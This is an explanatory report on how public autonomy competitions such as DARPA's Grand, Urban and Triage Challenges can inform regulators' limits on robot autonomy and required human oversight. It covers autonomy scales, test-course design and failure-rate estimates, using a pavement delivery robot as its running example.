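# Using public autonomy challenges to set limits on autonomy and required human oversight

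## What autonomy challenges are and what a regulator can learn from them

Before a driverless vehicle, delivery robot or drone enters public service, a public authority has to decide what it may do alone, where it may do so, and who must watch it. The authority often has little independent evidence, because the company seeking permission also chose the tests and holds the records. An autonomy challenge is one possible source of independent evidence. It is a publicly announced competition in which robots, vehicles, drones or software agents perform assigned tasks with limited or no human help, and judges score them by published rules. The US government has run such contests since 2004, in deserts, tunnels, mock disaster sites and computer networks.

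### The terms, with one robot as the example

A company might want to run small delivery robots on a town's pavements. To reach half of its customers, a robot would have to cross a road used by cars.

The robot's autonomy is how much of that crossing it does without a person directing it. Autonomy can vary within a single task: a robot might find the kerb, stop and line itself up alone, but wait for a person to judge whether the gap in the traffic is wide enough. An autonomy level is a grade on a scale of how the system and the person divide the work. The operating domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, speed, traffic and task) in which the company intends the robot to work or the authority allows it to. One example is signal-controlled crossings in daylight, on a dry road, with cars travelling at 30 km/h or less. A record of crossings without incident in that domain is weak evidence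 of how the robot would perform at a wet, unsignalled crossing at dusk.

An intervention is any action a person takes to change what the robot is doing during a run, such as tapping "wait" on a tablet or triggering an emergency stop. Teleoperation is direct control from a distance, such as steering the robot through a crossing from an office with a joystick and a video feed. A robot that crosses safely under teleoperation shows very little autonomy, so a contest result is of limited use to a regulator unless the judges recorded who was steering.

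Human oversight is a person's ability and duty to watch the robot, understand what it is doing, and correct or stop it. An employee monitoring forty robots on one screen may well have this duty but be unable to carry it out. In a contest, the human supervisor is the person the rules allow to watch the running systems and, within stated limits, take control.

Fallback is what the robot does to reach a safe state when it fails or loses contact with its supervisor. On the pavement, stopping is usually enough. In the middle of the road, stopping may be the worst choice, so the robot has to continue to the far kerb or turn back without help.

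An approval is the authority's decision to let the company sell or operate the robot under certain conditions. These might allow the robot to cross alone at signalled crossings by day, require a supervisor to release every other crossing, and prohibit crossing in snow. Each condition rests on a factual claim about how often the robot goes wrong in those circumstances under that level of supervision.

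### Competition, benchmark, standard test method, certification

People who cite contest results often fail to distinguish between competitions, benchmarks, standards and certification, which serve different purposes. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, define the last three and treat competitions as one source of benchmarks.

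A prize competition ranks only those who enter and rewards the best of them. If a town ran one for delivery robots, it would learn which of a dozen machines did best on its test road that week.

A benchmark is a set of standardised tests for measuring and comparing systems. Winfield and Studley call benchmarks informal standards, because a research community develops them without the drafting and approval procedures of a standards body. For the delivery robots, a benchmark would be a published layout of the crossing that any laboratory could rebuild, with dimensions, the speed of the dummy cars and a scoring formula. The best-known benchmarks for mobile robots come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which makes the individual tests out of wood so that others can copy them cheaply.

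The word "benchmark" comes from rifle testing, where testers clamped the rifle to a bench so that the spread of shots would not depend on the marksman. A regulator who must set a human role also needs to know how the operator affects performance. With NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, testers can compare different robots and also different operators on the same robot.

Winfield and Studley list the standard test method as one of five kinds of technical standard and define it as "a definitive procedure that produces a test result". It may have the same content as a benchmark, but it goes through a formal process in which expert volunteers draft the text and a recognised body reviews and approves it. A test method doesn't set which results are acceptable. For personal care robots, ISO 13482 sets the safety requirements and a separate document, ISO/TR 23482-1, sets out the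 test methods. With the test method alone, an authority might know that the delivery robot stopped 40 centimetres short of the dummy but have no agreed basis for deciding whether that is enough.

Certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The law often requires it for safety-critical systems, and a government agency typically carries it out or commissions it.

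Some organisers write the benchmark first and compute the contest scores from it. The EU's RockIn robot competition had task benchmarks, which tested a whole robot on a complete job, and functionality benchmarks, which tested a single subsystem in a precise set-up. euRathlon, a European search-and-rescue contest, and the later European Robotics League took the same approach. A regulator would want both kinds of benchmark, because a robot that fails to cross the road may have failed to detect the car or failed to brake for it, and the two faults call for different conditions.

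The best-documented case of a contest shaping a standard involves rescue robots. *Using Competitions to Advance the Development of Standard Test Methods* (Jacoff, Sheh and colleagues, 2012) credits the rescue league of RoboCup, an international robot competition held every year since 1997, with a crucial role in developing the test methods for these robots at the standards body ASTM International. Teams bring experimental robots at the limits of current capability, so the organisers learn early how well a test copes with future robots and can refine the apparatus quickly. NIST then validates the tests in exercises at emergency responders' training facilities before the ASTM committee standardises them. In *Best in Class*, Sheh and Jacoff also describe building student contests around the finished test methods. Both accounts come from people inside the programme, who had reason to think well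 of it. The course and its scoring method passed from contest to standard, but the robots' rankings did not.

The step from standard to certification depends on the law. Winfield and Studley stress that standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them binding. They point out that a personal care robot in a British hospital arguably falls under the workplace safety regulator, but the same robot in a private home falls under no regulator, even though a standard for it exists. They give no example of the complete route from a contest to a certificate.

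### Who runs challenges, and under what authority

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, has run most of the large autonomy challenges. The main legal basis for them is 10 U.S.C. 4025, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, which allows the Secretary of Defense, acting through named officials, to award prizes for outstanding achievements in research, technology development and prototype development that could serve military missions. Organisers must use a competitive process and advertise it widely. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering must approve any prize worth more than $20 million and any competition that awards more than $2 million in cash prizes. Congress doubled both thresholds in December 2025. According to the legislative history in the U.S. Code, the original version dates from 1999, and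 only DARPA's director held the power until 2006.

A prize under section 4025 can be a procurement contract, and the contest legally counts as a competitive purchasing procedure. A winner can therefore receive an order without a second round of bidding.

Civilian agencies rely on 15 U.S.C. 3719, *Prize competitions*, which Congress passed in 2010. The head of any federal agency may use it, and DARPA also used it for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated cyber-defence systems. Several of its conditions would suit a regulator. The agency must publish the subject, the eligibility rules and the basis for choosing a winner. Judges may not have financial or family ties to an entrant. Entrants accept the risk of injury and damage, and must carry liability insurance or show that they can pay, unless the agency waives that requirement.

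NASA and the Department of Energy have separate prize statutes, the U.S. Code's *Prize authority* and *Prizes for achievement in grand challenges of science and technology*. All four laws give innovation or achievement as their purpose, and none lists regulatory evidence. A regulator may still be able to run a challenge, because Section 3719 covers safety agencies and allows "other types of prize competitions" that an agency head thinks will stimulate innovation useful to the agency's mission. A road-safety agency could plausibly run a crossing contest to get better fallback behaviour or better tests, and keep the data.

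Organisers describe their aims in much the same terms as the statutes. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for the Triage Challenge, in which drones and ground robots help medics assess casualties, list three goals: better ways to detect signs of injury, a wider and more robust range of technologies, and a community of researchers across disciplines. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, examined 814 US federal competitions from 2010 to 2020, with about $243 million in prizes. They attribute the appeal to agencies largely to money and risk, since the sponsor generally pays only for success and the entrants bear most of the cost of failure. They sorted the contests by declared goal into seven categories, none of which covers evidence for a rule. Software (235) and ideas (202) were the most common goals, while technology demonstrations and hardware accounted for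 77.

One of their cases does show a regulator learning where people are still needed. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration invited algorithms that could spot anomalies in reports of adverse reactions to food, drugs and cosmetics. The agency learned more about the available techniques and their limits, because the background knowledge of human reviewers proved invaluable. However, it was deciding how to divide its own office work, not what to let a manufacturer sell.

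### Chronology, 2004 to November 2026

Herschbach (2026) reports in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* that a University of Maryland team won the DARPA Triage Challenge final, which took place 22 years after the first DARPA Grand Challenge.

| Date | Challenge |
|---|---|
| March 2004 | DARPA Grand Challenge |
| October 2005 | DARPA Grand Challenge, second running |
| November 2007 | DARPA Urban Challenge |
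| December 2013 | DARPA Robotics Challenge, trials |
| June 2015 | DARPA Robotics Challenge, finals |
| 2015 | euRathlon |
| August 2016 | DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, final |
| September 2021 | DARPA Subterranean Challenge, final |
| August 2024 | DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, semi-final |
| September–October 2024 | DARPA Triage Challenge, first event |
| August 2025 | DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, final |
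| September–October 2025 | DARPA Triage Challenge, second event |
| December 2025 | Drone Dominance, launch |
| August 2026 | DARPA Lift Challenge |
| November 2026 | DARPA Triage Challenge, final |

### Picking a winner and measuring a failure rate

Nearly all of these contests are meant to speed up a technology or choose a supplier. In Drone Dominance, the clearest example, the Pentagon bases the size of its orders on the rankings, with 14,000 drones from one leading company and 8,000 from another, according to Defense News' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026). A regulator instead needs to know how often an ordinary production model fails in a stated operating domain with an ordinary employee supervising it.

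Several features of a good innovation contest make that number hard to get. Under DARPA's *Terms and Conditions* for the Triage Challenge, the agency may change the rules at any time, including to admit a promising approach that the rules would have excluded. That makes sense if the aim is invention, but it makes one year's failures harder to compare with the next year's. DARPA also keeps the teams' technical briefs and code inside the government and its support contractors, so a US agency might get to see them, but a foreign regulator or the town with the delivery robots would not. Finally, the entrants are mostly prototypes operated by the people who built them. The winner of the Triage Challenge final worked under manual control for nearly 40% of each run, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

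NIST asks for 10 to 30 repetitions of a standard test to establish reliability, but contest teams seldom get that many attempts at the same task. Even 30 runs can't rule out a high failure rate. A 95% confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the observed runs at that level of confidence. If the delivery robot makes ten crossings without a fault, the bound is about 26%, and after thirty faultless crossings it is still nearly 10%. At that rate, a robot that crosses forty roads a day could fail almost four times a day. The winner's score is even weaker evidence of reliability, because the best score in a field of twelve probably owes something to luck.

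Failures in a challenge are easier for a regulator to use than successes. If a dozen well-funded teams all fail at an unsignalled crossing in the rain, the regulator has a fair reason to keep a person in charge there, since the ordinary product is unlikely to do better than the prototypes. A contest can therefore justify a restriction with much less data than it would need to justify a permission. Such a restriction may become outdated quickly, though. No vehicle finished DARPA's Grand Challenge in 2004, but a year later, as Crawford and Wulkan recount, five teams completed the course.

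## Stating which autonomy and which human role are to be tested

Failures at a wet, unsignalled crossing can justify keeping a person in charge there only if the organiser wrote down beforehand what the robots and the people each had to do. Judges watching a test road can count how often a robot starts into a gap that is too short, or time how long a supervisor takes to press stop, but they cannot tell from watching how autonomous the robot may be. Someone therefore has to break that broad question into narrow ones before anybody builds a course. Engineers have proposed scales for this since the 1970s, and road regulators have adopted one of them.

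### Grading who decides

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance and listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In the list's usual modern form, applied to the delivery robot at the kerb, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one, such as crossing behind the red van. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes. At level 7 it crosses and then reports to the person, at level 8 it crosses and reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

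For a regulator, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most, because at level 6 the robot goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it. If the supervisor looks away at level 5, the robot waits and the delivery is late, but at level 6 it enters the road. An organiser can test this by hiding a car from the robot's sensors, giving the supervisor a normal workload and counting how often the veto comes in time. From level 7 upwards, the report comes too late to prevent anything, so the supervisor would also need a live picture and a stop button.

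The list covers one decision at a time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) extended it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* so that a designer can choose a separate level for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, the robot might find cars entirely by itself but still need permission to go. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away from them, and can create new demands for coordination.

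Road regulators mostly use J3016, a scale from the engineering body SAE International. Its six levels differ mainly in who has to respond.

| SAE level | Who watches the road and responds to it | Who acts if the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Driver |
| 2 | Driver, while the system both steers and controls speed | Driver, at once and without a prompt |
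| 3 | System, within its operating domain | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within its operating domain | System, which brings the vehicle to a safe state |
| 5 | System, wherever a human driver could drive | System |

Level 2 and level 3 cars may look the same to an onlooker, since both steer and brake by themselves, but they need different tests. A level 2 driver has to notice a child in the road without any prompt, so the test should measure attention. A level 3 driver may attend to something else until the car signals them to take over, so the judges should measure how long the takeover lasts and how well the person drives just after it. For level 4, the organiser should deliberately introduce a fault with nobody available to take over.

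J3016 applies to motor vehicles on roads, so it doesn't cover pavement robots. But the 2021 edition distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, which is useful for such robots too. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice, and the vehicle still does the driving. For example, an employee who tells the robot that a parked lorry isn't going to move is assisting it.

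Manufacturers assign SAE levels to their own vehicles, and the level doesn't show how well a vehicle performs (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023, *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*). A shuttle that circles a sunny car park and a taxi that can drive through a snowy city could both be level 4. Because the level is a design claim, a regulator would still need to test it in a stated operating domain.

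### Grading the task and the place as well

NIST's scale, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from the human. NIST explained why with the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash cycle but which few people would call highly autonomous. Government agencies and contractors developed the scale in 17 workshops from 2003 to 2007. They started with "levels of autonomy" as the central concept and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

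On the human axis, NIST proposes measuring the share of mission time in which a person intervenes, the share of the plan that people prepare in advance, the operator's workload, and the level at which the operator gives orders, from assigning whole missions down to moving individual motors. Most of these are easy to record during a contest, but they can mislead. Suppose a 20-minute delivery includes four road crossings, and an employee takes 15 seconds to release the robot at each one. The employee is active for one minute, or 5% of the mission, so the robot looks 95% independent, even though that minute contains nearly all the danger from cars.

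Another risk is gaming. Gyagenda and Roth raise this about the disengagement rate, California's measure of how often test drivers had to take over from self-driving cars. A company can lower its rate by choosing quiet routes, good weather and a convenient time of day. This is less of a problem in a public challenge, because the organiser chooses the route and the hour.

Environmental complexity starts with the ratio of all the choices open to the robot to the choices that would meet its goal. In miles of flat, empty fields, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If the delivery robot could set off at any of ten moments and only two were safe, the ratio would be 5. The ratio misses some kinds of difficulty. NIST points out that a railway and a tunnel through rubble could both score 1, though one may be much harder to get through, and suggests also grading the difficulty of each solution.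 Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, time limits, precision, cooperation with other machines, and how much replanning the robot must do on the way.

NIST calls a single number that combines the three scores "probably an over-simplified index". An average can mislead even within one axis, because a robot that plans well but sees badly can't carry out a complex mission. In such a case NIST would take the lower score. The workgroup also admitted that the axes overlap, and it left several scales undefined, including the one for the search space around the robot. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a robotics course page, describes ALFUS as a model for combining test results, with drawbacks that prevent anyone from applying it directly.

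Still, separate axes are useful to an organiser. If the crossing and the delivery stay the same while the supervisor's job changes, any difference in results is much easier to attribute to that change. NIST also suggested, without testing the idea, that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do on each axis. A regulator could hardly use that as a formula, but it could sensibly write down the requirement first and then measure the gap.

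### Turning a task into required capabilities

Gyagenda and Roth go further than NIST in giving numbers. They borrow from job evaluation in industry, where assessors give skills 50% of the weight, responsibility 25%, effort 15% and working conditions 10%. For robots, they translate these into capability, reliability, responsiveness and environmental complexity. They then stop treating environmental complexity as a separate measure, because a harder environment leads to stricter requirements for two of the others.

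The method begins with a list of requisite capabilities, the minimum the robot needs to do the task. For delivery services, these are knowing its own location, controlling its motion, following a path, and planning its motion. Detecting objects is only auxiliary, so a delivery robot could satisfy the list without being able to detect a car. This list covers delivery in general, including medical supplies and disaster relief, so the town would have to make its own list for crossing roads and put detection on it. If the town wants a remote supervisor, its list should include communication too.

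Each capability then gets two scores. Reliability is the variance (a measure of spread) that the requirement allows in the robot's errors divided by the variance the robot actually shows. Responsiveness is the permitted response time divided by the actual response time. If the robot misses the requirement, the score is zero. The robot can work autonomously at a task only if every required capability scores at least 1 on both measures.

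Requirements differ from place to place, so a robot can pass in one domain and fail in another. Gyagenda and Roth illustrate this with two invented vehicles. Vehicle A holds its position across the lane to within 0.30 metres, which meets their 0.57-metre limit for motorways but not their 0.29-metre limit for built-up areas. It gets level 2 of 4, meaning full autonomy only where the reliability requirements are loose enough. Vehicle B meets both limits and gets level 4, which they call unconditional, although the example covers only motorways and built-up areas. Level 0 covers every system with an external controller or supervisor.

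For systems that pass, a second number shows by how much:

degree of autonomy = n² ÷ the sum, over all capabilities, of 1 / (reliability × responsiveness)

Here n is the number of requisite capabilities. If every capability only just meets its requirement, the degree equals n. Suppose the delivery robot has five capabilities and four exactly meet their requirements. In the fifth, motion control, the spread of its stopping position is half what the town allows, so its reliability score is 4, because variance is proportional to the square of the spread. If it also responds in half the permitted time, the product of its reliability and response-time scores is 8, and the degree rises from 5 to about 6.1. Even perfect motion control couldn't raise the degree above 6.25, so a team can't make up for mediocre detection with excellent steering. Vehicle A gets a degree of 27.5 on the motorway and B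 only 23.5, although B may drive in more places.

The formula has two faults. It measures spread and assumes that errors average out to zero, so a robot that always stops exactly 30 centimetres past the kerb would look perfectly reliable. The second fault, in how it scores detection, is worse. Gyagenda and Roth treat detection as a series of successes and failures, with a variance proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a detector that finds 2% of cars has the same variance as one that finds 98%. An organiser should correct both faults by setting a minimum detection rate and a maximum average error directly, and use the ratios only to compare robots that pass. The method also assumes that capabilities don't depend on each other and that the system is always available, which Gyagenda and Roth concede may be impractical in some applications.

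Listing requirements one capability at a time, as the framework does, is probably more useful than the formula. Applying the framework to the rules of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots exploring tunnels and caves, showed that the organisers had left most of the requirements for the teams to specify. A regulator therefore can't tell from the results whether a robot that found an object also moved safely on the way there.

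### Why one level per robot misleads

Autonomy scales often fail to tell systems apart. Gyagenda and Roth cite a comparison in which researchers applied ten scales to six unmanned aircraft. Only four scales could classify all six, and only one could do so without ambiguity. Even that one did not distinguish unsupervised flight from supervised flight or remote control, which is the distinction a regulator of human oversight needs.

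The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) criticises autonomy levels more generally. A task force of the board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and recommended that the department abandon the levels. Its central argument is that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change from one moment to the next. A system can therefore be at several levels at once. The delivery robot may be at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 while it keeps to the middle of the pavement and at level 5 when it has to leave the kerb, while still keeping its balance and tracking cars without asking anybody.

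The Defense Science Board blamed a misreading of Sheridan's work. Sheridan meant his levels to describe the state of the interaction at a given moment. Planners took them to mean that people hand over complete tasks, that a vehicle stays at one level, and that the levels are steps of increasing difficulty. In the board's view, programmes then pursued computer functions for their own sake and produced brittle designs, and the services had to add staff to fill the gaps.

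The task force proposed instead to examine each design by the person concerned (vehicle operator, team leader or mission commander), the phase of the mission, and the trade-offs that added autonomy brings. One of these trade-offs is between following a plan efficiently and noticing that the plan no longer fits. A contest can easily test this. The organiser closes the crossing on the robot's map halfway through a run, and the judges record whether the robot replans, calls for help or goes ahead anyway.

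The Defense Science Board's objection to levels of autonomy is persuasive, but the Board was writing for people who design and buy military systems, and it wanted them to use more autonomy. One of its complaints was that levels feed fears of machines out of control. A town council, by contrast, has to write a permission that a company can follow and an inspector can check. The objection rules out "this is a level 4 robot" as a condition of approval, but levels can still help if each one applies to a single function in a single phase, for example "level 5 for leaving the kerb at unsignalled crossings".

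### Specifying the person's job

A regulator can also specify the human role instead of grading the machine. A person "in the loop" controls the system continuously or must approve each action, while a person "on the loop" lets the system act but can override it. A remote operator can have either role, depending on whether they steer or watch. A third option is control by design, in which nobody stands ready to step in and the regulator relies on limits and on tests that the company completes before release. California's 2018 rules for testing cars with no one on board combined control by design with a remote human role, requiring safeguards in the vehicle and a two-way link to a remote operator.

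Each role calls for its own evidence. If a person approves every crossing, the regulator needs to know how well people judge gaps from a video feed. If a person can override the robot, that person needs a working control, enough information on the screen, and enough time to use both. If control is by design, the evidence has to come entirely from the machine's behaviour across the operating domain. The *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), a Pentagon guide to testing autonomous systems, says the key challenge is that no operator is in continuous control and the system has to observe, decide and act by itself in widely varying conditions.

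A rule about the human role is easier to enforce than a rule about autonomy, because an inspector can visit the control room and count the staff. Such a rule doesn't settle which functions the designer should give the computer and when, and the Defense Science Board's framework is better suited to that question. A more serious problem is that a company could comply on paper by having one employee watch forty robots on one screen. The rule therefore has to specify how many robots one person watches, what that person sees and how quickly he or she must act, and a challenge is a good way to find out which numbers are realistic.

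### The delivery robot as a table of questions

To turn these ideas into a course, the town picks one function and one phase, here the decision to leave the kerb and the crossing that follows. It also has to calculate the required detection distance. Suppose the road is 6 metres wide and the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, so crossing takes 4 seconds. With a 2-second safety margin, it needs a 6-second gap in traffic. A car at 30 km/h covers 50 metres in that time, so the robot, or the person who releases it, has to notice cars at least 50 metres away. At 50 km/h the distance would be 83 metres, which is one reason to include speed in the operating domain.

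The rows below are conditions and the columns are human roles. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | A person releases each crossing | A person watches ten robots and can stop any of them | A person answers when the robot calls | Nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled crossing, dry, daylight, cars at up to 30 km/h | If the person releases the robot on red by mistake, does it stay at the kerb? | If a car runs the red light, does the person stop the robot before it enters the car's lane? | If the signal is out of order, does the robot call and wait? | Does the robot start only on green and finish before the signal changes? |
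| Unsignalled crossing, otherwise the same | How often does the person, who sees only the video feed, accept a gap shorter than 6 seconds? | When the robot chooses too short a gap, how often does the person stop it in time? | How often does the robot start into too short a gap without calling? | How often does the robot choose a gap shorter than 6 seconds? |
| Unsignalled crossing, rain at dusk | How many more short gaps does the same person accept than by day? | How long does the person take to notice that one of ten cameras has blurred? | Does the robot recognise that its camera has blurred and call before it leaves the kerb? | How often does the robot miss an unlit car 50 metres away? |
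| Contact fails while the robot is in the road | Does the robot finish the crossing or turn back, without a further command? | How long does the person take to see which robot has dropped out, and what happens to the other nine meanwhile? | If nobody answers its call, is the robot off the road within 4 seconds? | Does the robot reach a kerb instead of stopping in a lane? |

Every cell names an event that the organiser can stage and a result that the judges can count or time. Questions such as "Is the robot safe in the rain?" and "Is there meaningful human control?" do not meet this standard. The table also needs a baseline, which the town can get by having an employee steer the robot over the same road by joystick. This shows how often a person in full control gets into trouble, which may be more often than people expect when the video is delayed or the lens is wet.

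Comparing results along a row shows what the person contributes, and comparing them down a column shows where a given role stops being enough. Suppose that at the unsignalled crossing employees accept short gaps as often as the robot chooses them by itself. Requiring a person to release each crossing would then add wages and delay without making anyone safer. If the employees do much better than the robot by day but no better in rain, the results support requiring human release only by day, and the town might have to forbid the crossing in rain or find a different role for the person.

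Several cells measure people as much as machines. A robot's builder will notice that a camera is blurred sooner than a new employee watching nine other robots. The town should therefore include the operator's training, the length of the shift and the number of robots per operator in the test conditions, along with the weather and the speed of the cars.

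## Designing courses that get harder in known steps

The town's table runs from a dry, signalled crossing by day to a robot losing its connection in the middle of the road. To turn these conditions into a course, the organiser has to decide which ones to make harder, how many to change between tests, how much to tell the teams beforehand, and which checks a robot must pass before it meets a real car. DARPA made these decisions three times between 2004 and 2007, for two desert races and one race through mock city streets.

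### Changing one condition at a time

The main variables for a ground robot are terrain, traffic, visibility, people moving nearby, and course length. Length differs from the others because a longer course mostly gives the robot more chances to fail in the same ways.

Suppose the delivery robot completes 19 of 20 crossings on a dry road by day. The organiser repeats the test at dusk and the robot completes 18, then goes back to daylight, wets the road and the robot completes 11. The town now knows that the wet road causes the trouble and can write a limit on wet roads into the approval. If the organiser had built a single loop with a dusk crossing, a wet crossing and a steep kerb, the robot might have finished half of its loops. A rival that copes well with rain but gets stuck on every second steep kerb might have done the same. The town would see two equal scores and wouldn't learn that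 one robot needs a ban on wet roads and the other needs a route with dropped kerbs.

Testing one variable at a time misses conditions that do harm only in combination. With four variables at two settings each, an organiser needs five set-ups to change them individually, 11 to add every pair, and 16 to cover every combination. At ten runs per set-up, these take 50, 110 or 160 runs. A sensible compromise is to test each variable alone, add the pairs that the robot will certainly meet (such as rain and dusk in November), and finish with a loop that mixes conditions to catch unexpected problems.

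### Two races across the desert

Research vehicles in the early 2000s tackled difficult terrain at very low speeds. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains, with a chart of difficulty against speed, that DARPA raised the speed for its first race and kept the navigation comparatively easy. Vehicles followed GPS waypoints along desert tracks, and the military wanted an average of 15 to 20 mph. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), an overview by the team that won in 2007, reports that the 2004 and 2005 races had no moving obstacles and that nobody could drive the course in advance.

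| | Grand Challenge, March 2004 | Grand Challenge, October 2005 | Urban Challenge, November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets on a closed air base |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Traffic | None | None | 30 cars with human drivers, plus the other robots |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Teams at the qualifying event | 21 | 43 | 35 |
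| Finalists | 15, of which two withdrew | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None; the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles | Five, four of them within the limit | Six |
| Winner's time | None | 6 hours 53 minutes | Just over 4 hours |
| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

In DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge, the leading vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, got stuck on a bank of earth in some mountain switchbacks. Another flipped over at its first right-angle turn, one got tangled in wire, and four never left the starting area. DARPA published the cause and the mile for every failure, but a regulator could have done little with the list. Only the Red Team's vehicle reached the switchbacks, so nobody could tell whether switchbacks would stop this kind of vehicle in general or whether this one had taken a turn badly.

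The qualifying stage had also let too many robots through. An organiser can keep out robots that can't manage the basics by using a gate, a test that a system must pass before it may enter a harder one. The 2004 gate was a safety inspection and a 1.4-mile course with fixed and movable obstacles. Eight teams completed that course, but DARPA admitted 15 to the race, so at least seven finalists had not finished the qualifying course.

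For 2005, DARPA used a longer series of qualifying stages. Teams sent in 136 five-minute videos, according to DARPA's (2006) report to Congress. Officials then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs over a standard 200-metre course. The 43 best went on to a 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill, a vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS. Before any of these runs, teams had to show that officials could stop their vehicle by radio. DARPA supplied the stopping device. An early draft of the 2004 rules had left that job to the teams, but in the April 2003 version of its *Rules*, DARPA took it over, along with the supervision of vehicles on the route. With one common device, spectators' safety didn't depend on each team's own design.

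DARPA told Congress that scores at each of these stages correlated well with results in the race. It gave no figures, and it was judging its own selection method. If the claim is right, it is good news for a town with little money, since three runs over 200 metres cost far less than a desert race. (DARPA spent $7.8 million on the 2005 event, on top of the prize.)

The 2005 route had what DARPA called "graduated challenges". It began on a dry lake bed, continued through narrow gates, tight turns and underpasses, and ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent beside a sheer drop. Stanford University's Stanley won. *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2005) lists times of 7:04:50, 7:14:00 and 7:30:16 for the next three vehicles. The fifth, a 16-ton truck called TerraMax, spent the night idling in the desert because DARPA didn't want its crews following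 the truck in the dark.

Putting the steps of a course end to end spoils the measurement, because a vehicle that stops at mile 20 produces no evidence about mile 120. In DARPA's list of distances, the 23 vehicles drove a total of 492 miles within the first 30 miles of the route and 14 dropped out, one for every 35 miles driven. Over the rest of the route, the remaining nine drove 620 miles and four dropped out, one for every 155 miles. The dropout rate fell because the weaker vehicles had already gone, not because the road had become easier, so only the best vehicles reached the later, supposedly harder sections. An organiser can avoid this by making each step a separate station and sending every robot to every station, regardless of how it did at the last one.

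Comparing the two years is more informative than looking at either race alone because terrain, length and time limit stayed much the same. Most of the improvement from a best distance of 7.4 miles to five finishers therefore probably came from better vehicles, with some help from stricter gates and a different route.

### The Urban Challenge

In 2007 DARPA changed the course, traffic, length and funding of its challenge. The course moved to the streets of the former George Air Force Base in California, where vehicles had to merge, park, take turns at junctions and obey state traffic law at up to 30 mph. DARPA also gave some teams research money, which it had refused to do before. The share of finalists who finished rose from 22% to 55%, but because so much changed at once, the rise does not measure progress.

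The preparation was more systematic than the race. DARPA published its evaluation criteria in four steps: basic navigation, basic traffic, advanced navigation and advanced traffic (reproduced on the science blog Nuit Blanche, 2007). Each traffic step included the navigation step before it, so advanced traffic covered everything in advanced navigation plus merging, left turns, emergency braking and traffic jams. Teams could use the steps to report their progress. In April 2007, Leonard, Barrett and colleagues (2007) claimed in *Team MIT Urban Challenge Technical Report* that their car met all of the basic navigation criteria and some of the basic traffic criteria.

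At the qualifying event, DARPA tested different skills in three areas. DARPA describes Area A as a tight circuit where robots merged into and out of two-way traffic. Area B was a 2.8-mile course for keeping in lane, squeezing past parked cars and finding a parking space. In Area C, robots worked out whose turn it was at four-way stops, then had to find another route when they met roadblocks. A robot that did well in B and badly in A had a problem with moving traffic, and a regulator could have restricted its use in traffic.

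This time DARPA kept to its entry standard, admitting only 11 finalists although it had room for 20, according to Electronic Design's *DARPA Chooses Urban Challenge Semifinalists* (2007). Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 officials judged the vehicles using the California Driver Handbook. They converted mistakes into time penalties, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of Stanford's Junior and Virginia Tech's Odin. DARPA's archived account and its current web page disagree about whether Boss or Junior crossed the line first, but that mattered little once officials had reviewed the infractions overnight.

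McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, show that a finishing rate reveals little. Their team, which included Ford engineers, had estimated that its own truck would fail about once in 100 miles. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of finishing is e^(−rate × distance), which gave them 27% for the 132 miles of 2005. They then used the formula to estimate the whole field's failure rate from its results. Five of 23 vehicles finished the 132 miles, which implies 0.012 failures per mile, and six of 11 finished the 60 miles of 2007, which implies 0.010. These rates are almost identical, although the first course was empty desert and the second had traffic. McBride and colleagues warned that the numbers were tiny, that the calculation relied on large assumptions, and that a few of the 2007 finishers had some human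 help. The rate also doesn't distinguish between causes, since a truck stuck in sand and a car that turns across another's path each count as one failure.

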